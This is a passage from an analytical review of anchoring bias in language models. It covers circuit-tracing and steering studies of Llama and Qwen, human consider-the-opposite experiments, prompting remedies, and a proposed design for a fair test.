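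Noise also removes all information about the anchor, including that it is a number. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer replacing one meaningful prompt with another, because this changes one property and holds the rest constant. They add that results with noise depend heavily on the amount used, since a model given slightly too little may still recover the original answer.

The negligible effect of restoring the model's reply is more informative. It suggests that the reply is not an important route for the anchor's influence, at least on these six questions. In the early layers, the reply and the anchor might matter only in combination, since "Lower" is of little use while the number it refers to is still scrambled. Restoring either alone would then miss their joint effect. But by layer 15 of the clean run, the state at the reply could already contain information from the intact anchor.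 Restoring that state would also restore any such information, yet it made almost no difference.

### A matched control and a measure with a direction

Owusu and colleagues avoid several of these problems by using their control prompts with Xs, rather than noise. They put slot-machine sentences before 100 questions from human anchoring experiments. One question has a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. The nine lettered options include the true answer, both anchors and values in between. The researchers varied the order of the options so that a preference for particular letters would not distort the results.

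They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so one of their four models is the one that Huang and colleagues traced. Their measure is a logit difference:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

If m is lower with the anchor than with the Xs, the anchor's option has risen relative to the correct one. The table compares the change in m with the change in the model's expected answer, which is the average of the nine values weighted by their probabilities.

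| Model | Change in expected answer, % of the range of options (low anchor, high anchor) | Change in m (low anchor, high anchor) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −11.2, +13.4 | −1.28, −2.29 |
| Qwen, tuned | −14.1, +20.2 | −3.69, −7.10 |
| Llama, base | −3.5, +4.2 | −0.12, −0.31 |
| Llama, tuned | −6.3, +2.3 | −0.78, −1.41 |

All the average shifts are in the expected direction, but their sizes differ greatly. A fall of 0.12 in m lowers the odds of the correct option against the anchor's option by 11%, while a fall of 7.10 divides those odds by about 1,200.

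Questions with a larger fall in m also tended to show a larger shift in the expected answer. For high anchors, the rank correlation was 0.75 in the base Llama model but only 0.18 in the tuned one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can fall because the correct answer becomes less likely, without the other answer becoming more likely. If that often happened in the tuned Llama model, some of the pathways found there may make the correct answer less likely without moving the model's answer towards the anchor.

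### Estimating the effect of every connection

Owusu and colleagues treat the network as a graph whose components are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A connection carries one component's output to a later component. A circuit is a subset of the components or connections that reproduces the behaviour being studied.

Patching every connection separately would take far too long. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads in each of its 28 layers, and each head has three separate inputs, which gives about 936,000 connections. Attribution patching estimates all their effects together from a few runs:

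estimated effect = change in the signal between the two prompts × gradient of m

The gradient is the rate at which m changes for a very small change in the signal. If the anchor raises a signal by 2 units and the gradient is −0.3 per unit, the estimated effect on m is −0.6.

This assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the change. If the gradient is zero at the starting point, the estimate is zero, even if m would fall sharply further along. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the single-gradient method. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced an improved version that averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. This version found better circuits on many tasks, although full activation patching still sometimes outperformed it.

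### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

A high score is only an estimate, so Owusu and colleagues checked the selected connections by intervening on them. They ran the control prompt, kept the states in the circuit as they were, and replaced everything else with the states from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries the anchor's effect, protecting it should protect the answer. Faithfulness is the share of the effect that this prevents:

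faithfulness = (m with circuit protected − m anchored) ÷ (m control − m anchored)

Suppose m is 3.0 in the control run and 1.0 in the anchored run. If protecting the circuit raises m to 2.8, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.8 − 1.0) ÷ (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.9. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the model favours the correct option more strongly than it did without an anchor. For example, it would be 1.2 if m rose to 3.4.

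Owusu and colleagues repeated the test with circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and used the area under the resulting curve as an overall score. The table gives the range across the four models and both anchors.

| Method | Circuits made of components | Circuits made of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0.36–0.67 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.60–0.71 | 0.92–0.97 |

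Circuits made of connections did much better than circuits made of whole components. Owusu and colleagues reasonably conclude that anchoring depends more on pathways between components than on isolated "biased" components. But the advantage is only weak evidence about anchoring in particular, because the same pattern appears in earlier work on other tasks, as they note. Selecting connections is more precise, since it can keep one use of a head's output and discard the others.

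The overall score also makes the circuits look smaller than they are. Random sets of connections usually score about 0.25, because they recover none of the effect even when they include half the network. A circuit that recovered none of the effect at 5% of the network and all of it at 10% would score 0.925. For low anchors in the tuned Llama model, the overall score is 0.915, but the top 5% of connections recover only 41% of the effect. Even a 5% circuit is hardly small, since in Qwen it has about 47,000 connections.

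### Early layers in Llama, later layers in Qwen

To locate the pathways, Owusu and colleagues added up the sizes of the scores for all connections starting in each layer. In the two Llama models, most of the total came from earlier layers, with a sharp drop after the middle. In the Qwen models, more of it came from the middle and late layers. Instruction tuning hardly changed either pattern.

The Llama result broadly agrees with Huang and colleagues, who tested only a Llama model. The Qwen result shows that their conclusion doesn't extend to language models in general. But Huang and colleagues asked at which layers a particular token's state still matters, while Owusu and colleagues asked where important connections begin. A connection that begins in layer 5 can end in layer 30, so an early start doesn't mean the processing finishes early.

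Adding up the scores also favours early layers, because they have more connections. A head in the first layer can send its output to heads in every later layer, while a head in the second-to-last layer can reach only those in the last. This could exaggerate how early the effect is in Llama, but it can't explain why the effect is later in Qwen. Dividing each layer's total by its number of connections would be an easy way to check for this bias.

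### Which parts the pathways join

Connections between two attention heads make up about 95% of all connections but only 68 to 80% of the top 5%. Connections between a head and a feed-forward block are heavily over-represented among the top 5%. In the base Qwen model, they make up about 30% of the top connections for either anchor, but less than 5% of all connections.

Owusu and colleagues infer that feed-forward blocks contribute mainly through attention heads rather than through one another. That is true by number of connections, but there are very few direct connections between feed-forward blocks. The base Qwen model has only 378, and the published percentages imply that roughly 280 of them are in the top 5%. A feed-forward block is much larger than a single head, so its connections would probably rank highly on many tasks. Still, these results don't support the idea that attention heads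 alone carry the number to the answer.

### Low anchors, high anchors and instruction tuning

Within each model, the top 5% of connections for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors share about two thirds of their members. Two random sets of this size would share only 5%. The corresponding sets for a base model and its tuned version overlap almost as much, at 64 to 66%.

Owusu and colleagues also tested each circuit in the other setting, because overlap alone doesn't show that one circuit can replace another. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the connections.

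| Model and anchor tested | Own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the base or tuned counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
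| Llama tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Circuits transfer fairly well between low and high anchors, but less reliably between base and tuned models, especially for low anchors. Owusu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning keeps the broad pathway but changes which connections matter most.

The table also suggests that the rankings are noisy. For low anchors, the high-anchor circuit recovered more of the effect than the model's own low-anchor circuit in all four models, though only slightly more in base Llama. High anchors changed m about twice as much as low ones, which may make the relevant connections easier to identify. If so, some of the apparent effect of instruction tuning could come from ranking the low-anchor connections inaccurately.

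Values far above 1 are a problem too. When Owusu and colleagues protected the high-anchor circuit in the tuned Qwen model and tested it with low anchors, m rose well above its control value. They cap such results at 1 when averaging, which treats them as perfect recovery.

The results for low and high anchors probably look similar partly because of the control. Both tests compare a number with a string of Xs, so both detect connections that respond to any number. Patching directly between prompts with 15 and 49 would remove that shared response and leave only the effects that depend on the number's value.

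### When the anchor pushes the answer away

Because the anchor is always one of the nine options, the model could favour it just by matching strings. When people or models write their own answers, they have no listed option to match, so the circuits may differ.

The number of options also matters. Owusu and colleagues counted the questions on which the low anchor lowered the expected answer and the high anchor raised it.

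| Model | Two options | Five options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 87% | 76% | 85% |
| Llama, tuned | 38% | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen, base | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen, tuned | 2% | 40% | 66% |

The tuned Qwen model showed the strongest anchoring with nine options, but with two options its answers usually moved away from the anchor. High anchors lowered its expected answer by 42% of the range between the two options, and low anchors raised it by about 11%.

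Owusu and colleagues treat this as a reason to use nine options, which is sensible if the aim is to study anchoring. But they therefore traced the circuits only where the number attracts the answer, and no one seems to have traced the reversed effect. The reversal may occur because the tuned model treats an option mentioned in an irrelevant sentence as a trap, and this may matter more when there is only one alternative.

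### Steering the internal state

Another way to study a bias inside a model is activation steering, which involves looking for a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to the bias, then subtracting that direction while the model answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about ten times larger than the models in the circuit study. Anchoring was one of 30 biases that the paper grouped as biases of judgement.

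They first trained a simple classifier to recognise a bias from the model's internal states. It was more than 99% accurate, but they realised it was detecting an extra instruction that appeared only in the unbiased prompts. They then gave both sets of prompts similar guidance, with one version describing earlier examples as reliable indicators and the other saying they weren't. The classifier was still almost perfect, but the wording of the two versions differed, so it may only have been recognising which advice the prompt contained.

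Steering reduced the measured bias in the judgement group by about 28%. The main search tested only layers 5, 10 and 15 of Llama's 80, and layers 0, 5 and 10 in Qwen. The best were layer 15 in Llama and layer 0 in Qwen. Because the search included no late layers, this result doesn't show that the effect is shallow. The classifier worked best around layer 40.

Steering along random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. In Qwen, steering against judgement biases lowered performance on other tests by 19 percentage points. Much of the reduction in bias could therefore come from disturbing the model in general. Because of this, and because it pools 30 biases, *CogBias* is very weak evidence about how anchoring works.

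### What the pathways imply for the four accounts

The attention account fits these results most easily. Low and high anchors act through similar pathways, as they would if the model were matching the number with one of the options. But feed-forward blocks are also heavily involved, so the model may be doing further processing. And a pathway that always raised the matching option's score couldn't on its own explain why the tuned Qwen model avoids that option when there are only two.

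The adjustment account predicts that early layers push the answer towards the anchor and later layers push it back. Owusu and colleagues ranked connections by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so their circuits can include connections that push the answer away from the anchor as well as towards it. Plotting the positive and negative scores separately by layer would be a simple first test. Finding late connections that oppose the anchor wouldn't prove adjustment, since they could also favour an independently recalled answer, but finding none would count against it.

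Feed-forward blocks often retrieve facts, so their involvement is compatible with selective accessibility, but it is weak support because these blocks take part in almost everything a model does. A better test would use the second mention of "fjords" in a comparison question. Researchers could save the model's states at that word after a high anchor and insert them into a run with a low anchor. If the answer rose, the anchor must have changed something the model represents there. Researchers would then need to check that those states did not simply encode the anchor number.

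Neither tracing study tests the evidence account, because neither varies how reliable the number is. The reversal with two options may support that account, since a careful reader might well distrust an answer that appears in an irrelevant sentence. Tracing the same questions with two options and with nine could show whether the model does something similar. If the circuit found with nine options still favoured the anchor's option when there were only two, while other connections opposed it, the model would be copying the number and then overriding it. If the circuit itself reversed, its effect would depend on the available answers, and simple copying would not describe it well.

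## Whether asking a model to consider the opposite helps

Most attempts to reduce anchoring in people have failed. Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned participants about the effect and told them its direction, but the participants still followed the anchor. Considering the opposite, which means giving reasons why the anchor or one's own first answer might be wrong, has worked better.

### Car experts and public managers

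In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested the method on 60 men who repaired or sold cars for a living. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each man's workplace and asked whether a dent was still worth fixing. The experimenter suggested a price for the car of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, asked whether that was too high or too low, and then asked for the man's own estimate. Before asking half of the men for an estimate, he also told them that a friend had called the high price too high, or the low price too low, and asked them for arguments against that price.

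*Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, reported a 2020 online experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one task, participants set the maximum number of working days their staff could take to answer a citizen's email, after considering whether it should be higher or lower than an anchor of either 2 or 90. In the other, they rated an employee's performance out of 100, with the previous year's rating as the anchor. Half of the participants first listed two reasons why the anchor might be too low or too high.

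| Judgement | No reasons (low anchor, high anchor) | Reasons against the anchor (low anchor, high anchor) | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car, marks | 2,520 and 3,563 | 2,783 and 3,130 | 67% |
| Days to answer an email | 3.69 and 23.73 | 5.20 and 19.00 | 31% |
| Performance rating | 69.69 and 88.24 | 71.73 and 81.56 | 47% |

The anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16 for the car and from 0.23 to 0.16 for the emails. Giving reasons reduced the effect in all three tasks but didn't remove it. Nagtegaal and colleagues suggest that people follow anchors for several reasons, such as thinking the number is relevant, and that the method may deal with only some of them.

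They asked for two reasons because longer lists can backfire. In a 2002 study of hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was predictable, listing two reasons reduced the bias but listing ten didn't. People who struggle to think of a tenth reason may conclude that the anchor was right. A language model can usually write ten reasons as easily as two, so this limit may not apply to it.

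### Why the result seemed to favour selective accessibility

Mussweiler and Strack derived the consider-the-opposite method from their selective accessibility theory. According to the theory, comparing the car with a price of 5,000 marks brings to mind its good points but not its faults. Arguing against the price brings up the faults, so people base their estimates on a more balanced set of facts. A warning or a prize for accuracy doesn't supply the missing facts, which would explain why those remedies failed.

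The experts' arguments give this some support. Among men who heard the high price, those who gave more arguments against it also gave lower estimates, although the correlation (−0.39) was only marginally significant. Among men who heard the low price, those who gave more arguments against it should have given higher estimates, but the correlation was −0.23 and not significant. Mussweiler and Strack point out that these men found few arguments, probably because the low price seemed reasonable to them.

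The other accounts can explain the result too. A friend's opinion that the price is too high is evidence about the car's value, whether or not the expert thinks of any faults. Nagtegaal and colleagues also indicated which way to adjust by asking why 90 days might be too long. If people adjust from the anchor, this could have helped, because Simmons and colleagues found that extra effort helps only when people know the direction.

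Two experiments compared reasons against the anchor with reasons that agree with it. In 1993, Chapman and Johnson asked 172 students how likely it was that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia, with anchors of 30% and 70%. Some students first wrote a reason why this would or would not happen. Mussweiler and Strack asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run in it. They used anchors of 20% and 80%, which they described as random. Some students listed three arguments for or against each outcome. The table shows how much higher estimates were after the high anchor than after the low one.

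| Reasons given | Troops to Yugoslavia, percentage points | German election, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with the anchor | 17.2 | 1.56 |
| Contradicting the anchor | 6.2 | −0.38 |

Selective accessibility predicts Chapman and Johnson's result. People already think of reasons that fit the anchor, so asking for one makes no reliable difference, while asking for a contrary reason gives them something new to consider. Chapman and Johnson found the same pattern in another experiment, where the anchor was the last two digits of each student's social security number. But in the Yugoslavia experiment, the difference between giving agreeing and contrary reasons was only marginally significant, so giving any reason may have helped a little.

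The German result looks different. Agreeing arguments doubled the gap and contrary ones reversed it, as if the arguments pushed estimates in their own direction whatever the anchor was. Mussweiler and Strack accept that the two effects add up. They suggest that people who are asked for arguments find new ones even when the anchor has already brought similar ones to mind. That is possible, but it means their account fits both columns of the table. Each group in the German experiment had only 10 or 11 students, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance.

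The disagreement also weakens an argument Chapman and Johnson make against a conversational explanation. They reason that if asking for reasons against the anchor worked as a hint, asking for reasons in its favor should too, and should strengthen anchoring. Asking for favorable reasons didn't strengthen anchoring in their experiments, but it apparently did in the German one.

### What each account predicts for a model

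A model could write reasons before its estimate just as people do, and the estimate could then draw on them. The four accounts differ on what else should work:

- On the selective accessibility account, reasons against the anchor should help more than other text of the same length, because they supply knowledge that the comparison left out.
- On the adjustment account, any extra reasoning should help, particularly if the model can tell which way to adjust.
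- On the evidence account, learning that the number is random should help most. A request for contrary reasons should help only if it suggests that the number is unreliable, or if the reasons contain real information.
- On the attention account, the benefit should be small as long as the number is still in the prompt. Repeating the number in the request could even strengthen the effect.

No published study appears to have asked a language model for reasons against a numerical anchor and measured how its estimate changed. The literature is growing fast and one may well have been missed, but direct tests are very rare at best. Several studies have tried related prompts, which are weaker evidence because they ask for something else. For example, Jhang tested a request for five weighted estimates, which asks for alternatives but not arguments. It helped one model and made another worse.

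In *Human bias in AI models?*, Nguyen (2024) tried to reduce anchoring with step-by-step reasoning and with an instruction to ignore the previous conversation. According to Lou and Sun, neither worked consistently across models, and Nguyen's study had only five questions, all about finance.

### Predictions from supposed experts

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun used questions from the prediction game that Yasseri and Reher studied. In 12 of them, the anchor was a prediction attributed to someone from the game, whom Lou and Sun treat as an expert. One question was what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 pm on a Sunday. The prompt gave the temperature on the previous Sunday, 68°F, and then either Tom's prediction of 60°F or Sally's of 76°F.

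These predictions had a very strong effect on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Lou and Sun then tried four remedies, with 30 runs per prompt. Dividing the differences they report by the differences between the predictions, and averaging over the 12 questions, gives these anchoring indices:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
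| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The only decrease was from 0.88 to 0.87. This is some evidence against the adjustment account, which predicts that extra reasoning should have helped. But a forecaster's prediction is reasonable to rely on, and thinking longer about a good hint need not make a model rely on it less.

The instruction to ignore the prediction was also a poor test. The prompt still asked for an educated guess "based on the provided information", so a model that followed the prediction may have been resolving conflicting instructions badly. The prompt also attributed the prediction to an expert, which may have made it more credible, and added a request to state principles first.

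Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both predictions together. On one question, its average answer was 68 without a prediction. With step-by-step reasoning, the average was 60.9 after one prediction and 75.7 after the other. With both predictions, it was 68.5. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's original answer, and showing both brought its answer close to the original.

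On the other four questions, GPT-4's answers remained far from the original. One went from 6 to 10, and another from 234,700 to about 453,500. For all 12 questions, the answer with both predictions was fairly close to the average of the two answers with a single prediction. This suggests that both predictions still affected the answer, and that their effects cancelled out when they pushed it in opposite directions. Lou and Sun reasonably recommend gathering hints from several angles, but they don't claim that this eliminates the effect of any single hint. It would not protect a user who happened to collect two high estimates.

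The "bias-free" comparison is also only GPT-4's answer to a prompt without a prediction. That prompt still contained a number, such as the previous Sunday's temperature, so this answer may have been anchored too.

### Setting independent criteria

Huang and colleagues tested several remedies on SynAnchors with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The most successful was a prompt they call "Anti-DP" (anti-dual-process). After the ordinary conversation, they tell the model to set its own criteria for the answer before accepting any reference value. The prompt includes the question "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning and then gives a new answer.

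The table compares asking a model to consider the opposite with telling it to think carefully and with asking it, in an extra turn, to rethink its answer. It gives the percentage of questions that met the criterion for anchoring.

| Prompt | Llama, comparison questions | Llama, incidental anchors | Llama, all | Qwen, comparison questions | Qwen, incidental anchors | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
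| Ordinary | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Set independent criteria | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

Independent criteria halved Llama's rate on comparison questions and lowered Qwen's. The rate for incidental anchors rose in both models, and in Qwen the increase cancelled the benefit. With at most 60 comparison questions and 40 incidental anchors, only Llama's fall on comparison questions is clearly larger than chance would usually produce. This is based on a rough test that treats the two sets of results as independent.

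The instruction's wording may explain the difference between the two kinds of question. The 2500 in the fjord prompt is plausibly a reference value, so an instruction to do without one makes sense. The slot machine's 114 has no apparent bearing on a pelican's weight, but the instruction implies that it might be a reference value. Free reasoning may also make answers vary more, and the study's measure for incidental anchors can count that variation as anchoring.

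Huang and colleagues' study can't show whether the criteria or the extra reasoning helped on comparison questions, because it had no prompt that allowed 128 tokens of reasoning without mentioning criteria. A request to rethink also gave the models a second attempt and did little good, but this is weak evidence that the criteria made the difference. The general instructions told the models to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, and a model that rethinks under those instructions may simply write another number. Advice to think carefully likewise adds hardly any computation if the model still replies with a single figure.

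Setting criteria also differs from considering the opposite. A model that sets criteria works out how to answer the question without the anchor, and it can do that without giving any reason why the anchor is wrong. If this reduces the anchor's effect, the most likely explanation is that the model forms its own estimate, which is consistent with all four accounts.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on unbiased conversations. The overall rates fell only slightly, to 33.3% for Llama and 37.0% for Qwen. These figures understate any improvement, because the researchers retested only the questions they had not used in training and kept the original results for the rest.

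### "Could you be wrong?"

The closest thing to consider-the-opposite in recent work on models is a follow-up question that Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, put to ChatGPT-4o after it had answered. Hills gives three demonstrations:

- ChatGPT had to assign words such as "home" and "salary" to either Sara or John. It gave the domestic words to Sara and the professional ones to John. After the follow-up question, it replied that it had followed traditional stereotypes.
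- It chose an answer to a medical question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist, even though one option was "I don't know or cannot answer". After the follow-up question, it noted that the disorder seemed to be fictional.
- It described the "too much choice" effect, in which people with more options supposedly choose less often or are less satisfied, without mentioning that a large review of experiments had found an average effect close to zero. After the follow-up question, it brought up the controversy.

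Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The demonstrations show that models can produce relevant doubts they left out of a first answer, which the method requires. None of the demonstrations involves a numerical anchor, and Hills doesn't measure how far any answer moved.

A model can also identify a fault without correcting it. In the first demonstration, ChatGPT offered to revise its list but didn't. All three first answers had a real flaw, so we don't know how often the question would make a model abandon a good answer.

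Hills cites one human experiment that did involve factual estimates, in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people to consider how their first estimate might be wrong and then make a second one. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy much more for these people than for those who just guessed again. Averaging helps because the errors in the two estimates partly cancel out, so it can improve accuracy even if the second estimate is no less anchored than the first. A test on models should therefore examine the second estimate separately from the average.

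### How the method could seem to work when it hasn't

A model's contrary argument may contain a number of its own. Suppose that a model answering the avocado question gives its own estimate of 6.75 a weight of 0.6 and the numbers in the text a combined weight of 0.4. After the high anchor of 10.85, it argues that the true value could be as low as 3. After the low anchor of 3.65, it argues that the value could be as high as 10. If the anchor and the new number share the weight equally, the answers are

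0.6 × 6.75 + 0.2 × 10.85 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.82

0.6 × 6.75 + 0.2 × 3.65 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.78

The anchoring index falls from 0.40 to less than 0.01, but the numbers in the text have as much influence as before. This is probably what happened when GPT-4 saw both predictions. In a real model, the counter-anchor may not balance the anchor so closely, and a more extreme one would push the answer too far the other way.

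The request may also repeat the original anchor, as it did in Nagtegaal and colleagues' survey. Attention heads can then also pass on the number from this second copy, which is closer to the answer. If the argument does help, the repetition could hide part of the benefit.

Asking for arguments also makes the response longer. A model that writes three sentences about Norway's coast before it estimates the number of fjords has done more computation than one that answers immediately, and it may have worked out an estimate of its own. Any benefit could come from this extra reasoning, whichever side the sentences argue for.

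Finally, a smaller shift may not mean a better answer. A model that always answered 50 would have an index of 0. An anchor can also have little effect because the model is confidently wrong, as Owusu and colleagues point out. In the car experiment, the experts were more consistent when they gave arguments, but whether they were more accurate depends on which value is taken as true. An independent expert had put the car's value at 3,300 marks for an owner selling to a dealer and 4,500 for a customer buying from one. When the experts gave arguments, the average error of the low-anchor and high-anchor means fell from 522 to 344 marks measured against 3,300, but rose from 1,459 to 1,544 measured against 4,500.

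Mussweiler and Strack themselves warn that the method can distort an accurate judgement if people correct for an influence that wasn't there.

### A fair test

A fair test would combine each anchor with each kind of reason, as the Yugoslavia and German election experiments did, and add controls for the problems above. It could work as follows:

1. Choose quantities that the model knows roughly but not exactly. Its answers without an anchor should vary but stay within a plausible range.
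2. Assign the anchors at random and describe them as random. Kapetanovic and colleagues did something similar when they drew prior scores independently of the quality of the text. Some anchors should be close to the true value, so that a prompt that merely pushes answers away from the anchor will make them worse.
3. Have the model write a passage of fixed length before its estimate. It should give reasons why the quantity might be large, reasons why it might be small, or neutral facts about the subject. A fourth version should be about something unrelated.
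4. Forbid numbers in the passage, and don't repeat the anchor in the request.
5. Make the same requests without any anchor, to see how far the reasons move the estimate on their own.

If reasons moved the estimate much more when they contradicted the anchor than when they agreed with it, that would support selective accessibility. If neutral facts narrowed the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates just as much as the reasons did, extra reasoning would be the better explanation. If the reasons moved estimates by the same amount with a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor, they would be shifting the estimates without changing the anchoring effect.

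Another control would separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of being asked for them. The prompt could ask for the estimate first and the reasons afterwards. The model would then have read the request but written no reasons when it gave its estimate, so any improvement would have to come from the request, perhaps because it suggests that somebody doubts the number. People could be tested in the same way, but the order is easier to enforce in a model, which writes one token at a time and can't make notes before answering.

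The researchers should report the error of each answer as well as the index, and whether the spread of answers changed. They should also control how much the model reasons before it answers. A current reasoning model may well argue against an implausible anchor without being asked, and an added instruction would then seem to do nothing. Lou and Sun tested their remedies only on models from 2023 and 2024, as did Huang and colleagues, so we can infer little from their results about how often current models do this.

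### Removing the number instead

If a number is known to be irrelevant, the simplest remedy is to delete it before the model reads the prompt. The prompts with a high and a low anchor are then identical, so any remaining difference between the answers is random. This follows from every account of the effect, so deletion can't help us choose between them, but it is a good standard for judging other remedies. If deletion is possible, an instruction that leaves an index of 0.2 is clearly worse. Deletion is also more thorough than suppressing attention heads, which reduced the effect of a high opening offer by only about 15% in the negotiation experiment by 武並 and colleagues.

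It is hard to decide what to delete. In the Ottawa question, a filter that removed every number would also remove the previous Sunday's temperature, which is useful. Instead, one copy of a model could identify the irrelevant sentences and pass only the rest of the prompt to a second copy, which would answer the question. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted most of the wrong solutions that they had correctly rejected when checking was their only task. A separate check might therefore work better than telling one model to ignore the number and answer in the same response, although nobody seems to have compared the two for anchors.

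An experimenter could also test the attention account by combining deletion with considering the opposite. The model would read the anchor and write its reasons without using numbers. The experimenter would then remove the anchor and run the model again on only the question and the reasons. If the estimate still depended on which anchor the model had read, the anchor must have influenced it through the reasons. Otherwise, the effect must require the anchor to be in the prompt.

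A partly informative number, such as a colleague's estimate, shouldn't be deleted or followed blindly. One solution is to ask the model for its own estimate without showing it the number, then combine the two figures using a fixed weight. The system's designer chooses that weight and can check it against past results.
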